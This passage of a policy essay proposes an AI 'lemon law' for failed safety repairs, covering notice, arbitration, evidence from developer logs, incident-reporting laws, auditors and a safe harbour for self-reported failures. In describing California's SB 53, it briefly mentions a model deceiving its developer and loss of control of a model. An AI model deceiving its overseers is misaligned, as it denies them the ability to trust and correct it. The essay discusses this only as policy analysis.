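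Fonseca-Kamana (2026), in *Mastering lemon-law mediation and the binding arbitration of attorney fees*, describes the procedure from a buyers' lawyer's perspective. Most buyers have never heard of the notice rule. They phone customer service, which doesn't start the 30-day clock, and can wait months for an answer. Many manufacturers refuse to pay more than $1,500 in legal fees for a claim settled before a lawsuit, often less than 40% of the bill. The lawyer can take the fee dispute to arbitration, and General Motors reported 218 such arbitrations in 2025 and 149 in the first two months of 2026. Many lawyers now refuse these early claims. Fonseca-Kamana has an interest in higher fees, but the arbitration counts come from General Motors. Kaufman (2026), in *One year later*, is still uncertain whether the reforms work. The legislature can review them in 2029, according to the RV Industry Association's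 *California Governor Signs SB 26 Into Law* (2025).

An AI lemon law could easily repeat the problem existing lemon laws have with notice. If only a letter to a special address started the repair deadline, a developer could ignore thousands of complaints sent through the feedback button in its own app. Any report with enough detail to investigate should count as notice, however it arrives.

### Whether lemon laws make cars better

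In theory, a manufacturer that has to buy back bad cars will build better ones or repair defects properly the first time. It could also treat the buybacks as a business expense and raise its prices. Nobody seems to have shown convincingly which effect is larger.

It is hard to tell whether lemon laws have made cars more reliable. Manufacturers sell the same models nationwide, so a strict law in one state could improve cars in every state. By 1993 every state had a lemon law, which left no states without one for comparison. Cars have become more reliable since 1982, but foreign competition and better engineering alone could explain that.

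Lawsuit counts are also a poor measure of car quality. In 2024, Californians filed about 77 lemon cases per 100,000 residents, while Connecticut's programme received about four applications per 100,000. The Connecticut figure leaves out buyers who went to court, but people in both states buy much the same cars, so most of the gap must come from differences in lawyers, penalties and procedure.

Comparisons between brands have a similar weakness. Auto Remarketing's *Study shows OEMs involved in most lemon law cases* describes a California law firm's count of one case for every 2,021 BMWs sold from 2013 to 2016. The firm's managing partner doubted that a BMW or a Ford was 20 or 30 times more likely than a Toyota to be a lemon, and thought the biggest factor was probably how dealers handle complaints. A lemon-law firm's publicity is weak evidence, but her explanation fits the difference between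 the two states.

There is good evidence that lemon laws get money to buyers, but only weak evidence that they improve cars. Anyone proposing a lemon law for AI can expect it to compensate customers, but shouldn't count on it to make models safer unless it also includes the independent tests and the duty to restrict or withdraw a model.

### A claim for $60

Few lawyers would take the subscriber's $60 claim. Even with a penalty of twice her damages, she would recover only $180, while ten hours of a lawyer's time at $400 an hour would cost $4,000. The law could make the developer pay those fees, but the fights in California suggest the developer would dispute them.

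A fixed minimum award would help. California's Companion Chatbot Law already lets a person injured by a violation claim the greater of $1,000 per violation or actual losses, plus attorney's fees, which is enough to interest a lawyer. But paying $1,000 to each of ten million subscribers would cost $10 billion, which is out of proportion to most defects, so the minimum would be better suited to people who suffered some harm than to everyone who had paid for the service.

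The usual way to bring many small claims is a class action, but the developer's contract may rule that out. OpenAI's consumer terms in 2025 sent most American users' disputes to individual arbitration and barred class actions, although new users could opt out within 30 days. A state can't simply forbid such clauses, because the US Supreme Court held in 2011 that federal arbitration law overrides state rules that protect consumers' class actions from them.

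Car buyers have had an advantage in avoiding arbitration with manufacturers, because they usually sign their contract with a dealer. In July 2025 the California Supreme Court refused to let Ford rely on the arbitration clauses in its dealers' sales contracts, which Ford hadn't signed. A chatbot developer writes the customer's contract itself, so it wouldn't face this obstacle to arbitration.

An arbitration clause doesn't bind a state attorney general, who never agreed to it. This is a strong reason to let a public authority order refunds for everyone.

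### The developer has the logs

A chatbot user with a screenshot usually can't show whether anyone else reported the same failure or what the developer did about it. The developer has most of this information.

AB 1755 offers a useful model for obtaining evidence. It requires the manufacturer to hand over the car's complete warranty history, its service bulletins on related faults, recordings of the buyer's calls and its written policy for judging buyback requests. A similar rule could require an AI developer to produce the reported conversation, the update records described earlier, the number of similar reports and the results of every test of the repair. For other users' conversations, the developer should supply only counts, which an independent reviewer could check.

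A manufacturer's lawyer who misses the deadline for producing documents pays a $2,500 penalty, a small sum for a large company. But if the manufacturer keeps failing to comply, the court must bar it from presenting evidence about whether the car was defective or properly repaired. Under the same rule, an AI developer that repeatedly failed to produce its logs couldn't present evidence that its patch had worked.

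The rule would need an exception for privacy. Some business customers pay developers not to keep their conversations, and a hospital has good reasons to want this. The law shouldn't punish developers for honouring that request, but it could require them to preserve a conversation once someone reports it, and to keep the test results regardless.

### People who bought nothing

Lemon laws protect the person who bought or leased the car. Florida's arbitrators can order only a refund or a replacement plus related charges, and an owner who can't return the car doesn't qualify, according to case summaries from the Florida Office of the Attorney General. These remedies would not help people harmed or endangered by an AI product someone else bought or operates, such as a pedestrian hit by a driverless taxi, a woman whose photograph a stranger altered with Grok, or a road worker who had to jump out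 of a Waymo's way.

People who are harmed by an AI system but aren't its customers can sue over their injuries under other laws, and a refund would make no sense for them. But they need a way to report the defect, because the customer may not want to. For example, a man who gets a chatbot to make a fake nude image of his colleague has what he wanted and little reason to report it. If only customers could start the repair deadline, that defect might never be counted.

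The law should therefore separate the right to report from the right to a refund. Anyone affected by a failure, or a parent or charity acting for them, could file a report that starts the developer's time limit. If the developer missed the deadline, whoever filed the report could ask a regulator or court to order the independent test. A charity has already acted for affected people in the Dutch case against xAI. Rivals and pranksters might file false reports, but the regulator could fine people who made them up.

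### What developers already report

California and New York have laws that require the developers of the largest models to report serious incidents, and six companies have promised the White House they will hire outside auditors. The table shows how much each measure would help with a failed repair.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 1, 2026 | Due to take effect January 1, 2027 | Voluntary, signed September 29, 2026 |
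| Duty | Report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Report safety incidents to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours | December 31, 2026 |
| Covers a chatbot that coaches one child in self-harm? | Normally no | Normally no | Depends on standards due January 31, 2027 |

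SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also covers injuries from the theft of a model's weights or from losing control of a model, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. New York's definition is now largely the same. The conduct alleged in Emma's complaint against Google would probably fall outside both laws, and so would Grok's image editing, even though it affected far more people.

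Still, the laws provide a place to send reports and a deadline. California also lets members of the public report incidents. A legislature could add the list of safety-relevant behaviours to the definition of an incident and require a second report on each repair, with its date and test results. It would also have to change who can see the reports, because California exempts them from its public-records law and will publish only anonymised summaries. A customer therefore couldn't use them to prove that a developer had already failed to repair the same defect. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53.

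Reuters reported on December 3, 2026 that the companies in the White House accord are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due. An auditor hired in December could start work without knowing what it will have to check, although the company can presumably revise the contract later. The announced terms don't seem to require these auditors to test repairs as well, though it would be easy to ask them to.

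### Customers, regulators or auditors

Car law already has something like the planned AI audits. A federal rule requires an annual audit of arbitration schemes such as BBB Auto Line, which the Better Business Bureau's national organisation runs for General Motors, Ford and other manufacturers. BBB Auto Line chooses its own auditor. *2024 Audit of BBB AUTO LINE*, by Mac Murray, Shuster and Lynskey, surveyed consumers who had accepted an award or settlement. In 40 of 167 cases (24%), they said the remedy was late or still unfulfilled after the deadline.

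In 23 of those 40 cases, the consumer hadn't answered the scheme's follow-up letter. When ten days pass without a reply, the scheme assumes the manufacturer has performed on time and satisfactorily. The audit was useful because it asked consumers directly instead of relying on the scheme's records. An AI auditor could make the same mistake as the scheme by treating a complaint as resolved because the user didn't write again, when she may have given up on the chatbot or on complaining about it.

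| Enforcer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | They can act without waiting for an official | Small claims, little evidence, and no claim for people who bought nothing |
| A regulator | It can demand logs and order a remedy for everyone | It may be slow, short of staff or unwilling to act |
| Independent auditors | They can test repairs often and have the technical skill | They can't order anything, and the developer may choose and pay them |

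A regulator should probably do most of the enforcement. It can keep a single count of repair attempts for each defect, while separate courts might count the same repairs differently. It should also assign the auditor, so that an audit firm doesn't lose a client for finding that a repair failed. Developers would still pay, through a levy like Connecticut's $3 fee. One cent a month for each of ten million subscribers would raise $1.2 million a year. At $50 an hour, the 250 hours needed to judge 15,000 answers would cost $12,500, so the levy would pay for 96 such tests a year.

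Customers would still need a right to sue if the regulator did nothing. NHTSA's check on Tesla's Autopilot recall is still open, and a new administration can lose interest in a case. The law could let customers, or an organisation acting for them, go to court if the regulator hadn't decided within perhaps 90 days of a missed second deadline. The court would have the auditor's test results, so customers wouldn't need to prove the defect from screenshots.

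### Whether penalties would keep developers quiet

If two failed repairs lead to refunds and withdrawal, a developer has a reason not to find out that the second repair failed. California's civil penalty creates a similar incentive. It applies to willful violations, so a company that searches its logs and finds a defect is worse off than one that never looked.

Suppose a developer has already missed one deadline, and its private tests show that the second repair hasn't worked either. If it admits this, it will owe its ten million subscribers $60 each, or $600 million. If it hides the result and someone finds out, it will owe the refunds plus a penalty of twice that amount, or $1.8 billion in total. With a 20% chance of discovery, hiding the failure has an expected cost of $360 million, so a developer that cared only about money would stay quiet. Admission is cheaper only if the chance of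 discovery is above one in three.

The calculation leaves out injury suits, bad publicity and staff's consciences, which all give developers reasons to admit failures. But it shows why raising penalties alone is a clumsy solution. Penalties would have to be very large to deter concealment that is unlikely to be discovered, and honest developers would face them too if a court mistook an error for concealment. Independent tests work better because they raise the chance of discovery. Protecting employees who report hidden failures would raise it further. SB 53 already protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers, but reports about a chatbot that harms one user at a time would rarely qualify.

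The other approach is to reduce the consequences of admitting a failure through a *safe harbour*, which spares a company some penalties if it meets certain conditions. AB 1755 includes one for manufacturers that make prompt offers. American aviation has offered pilots similar protection since the 1970s. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, though the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

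An AI developer could get one extra 30-day repair period if it reported its own failed repair within 72 hours and kept the unsafe function off in the meantime. If the new repair passed the independent test, the developer would owe no civil penalty and no refunds beyond the value of the missing function. Suppose reporting and fixing the failure cost the developer $100 million in repairs, credits and lost business. Hiding it would then make financial sense only if the chance of discovery was below about 6%.

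Developers could abuse the extra period by admitting one failure after another, so each defect should qualify only once. A developer also shouldn't get the extra period after an outsider has reported that the repair failed, because its admission would reveal nothing new. The failed repair would stay in the public record and in the count.

Under California's AB 1755, the clock starts only with a formal letter, so a company can delay for months without losing its protection from penalties. The clock for an AI safe harbour should start when the developer's own staff or tests identify the failure. The developer would have to keep dated test records to prove when that was, and should lose the protection if a record is missing.

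The safe harbour should cover only penalties and refunds under the lemon law. If a chatbot helped a child hurt herself before the developer reported the failed repair, her family should still be able to sue, and to use the developer's report as evidence. Developers would be partly right to object that this discourages reporting, but a developer that could escape liability for an injury by filing a form within 72 hours would have much less reason to prevent the injury.
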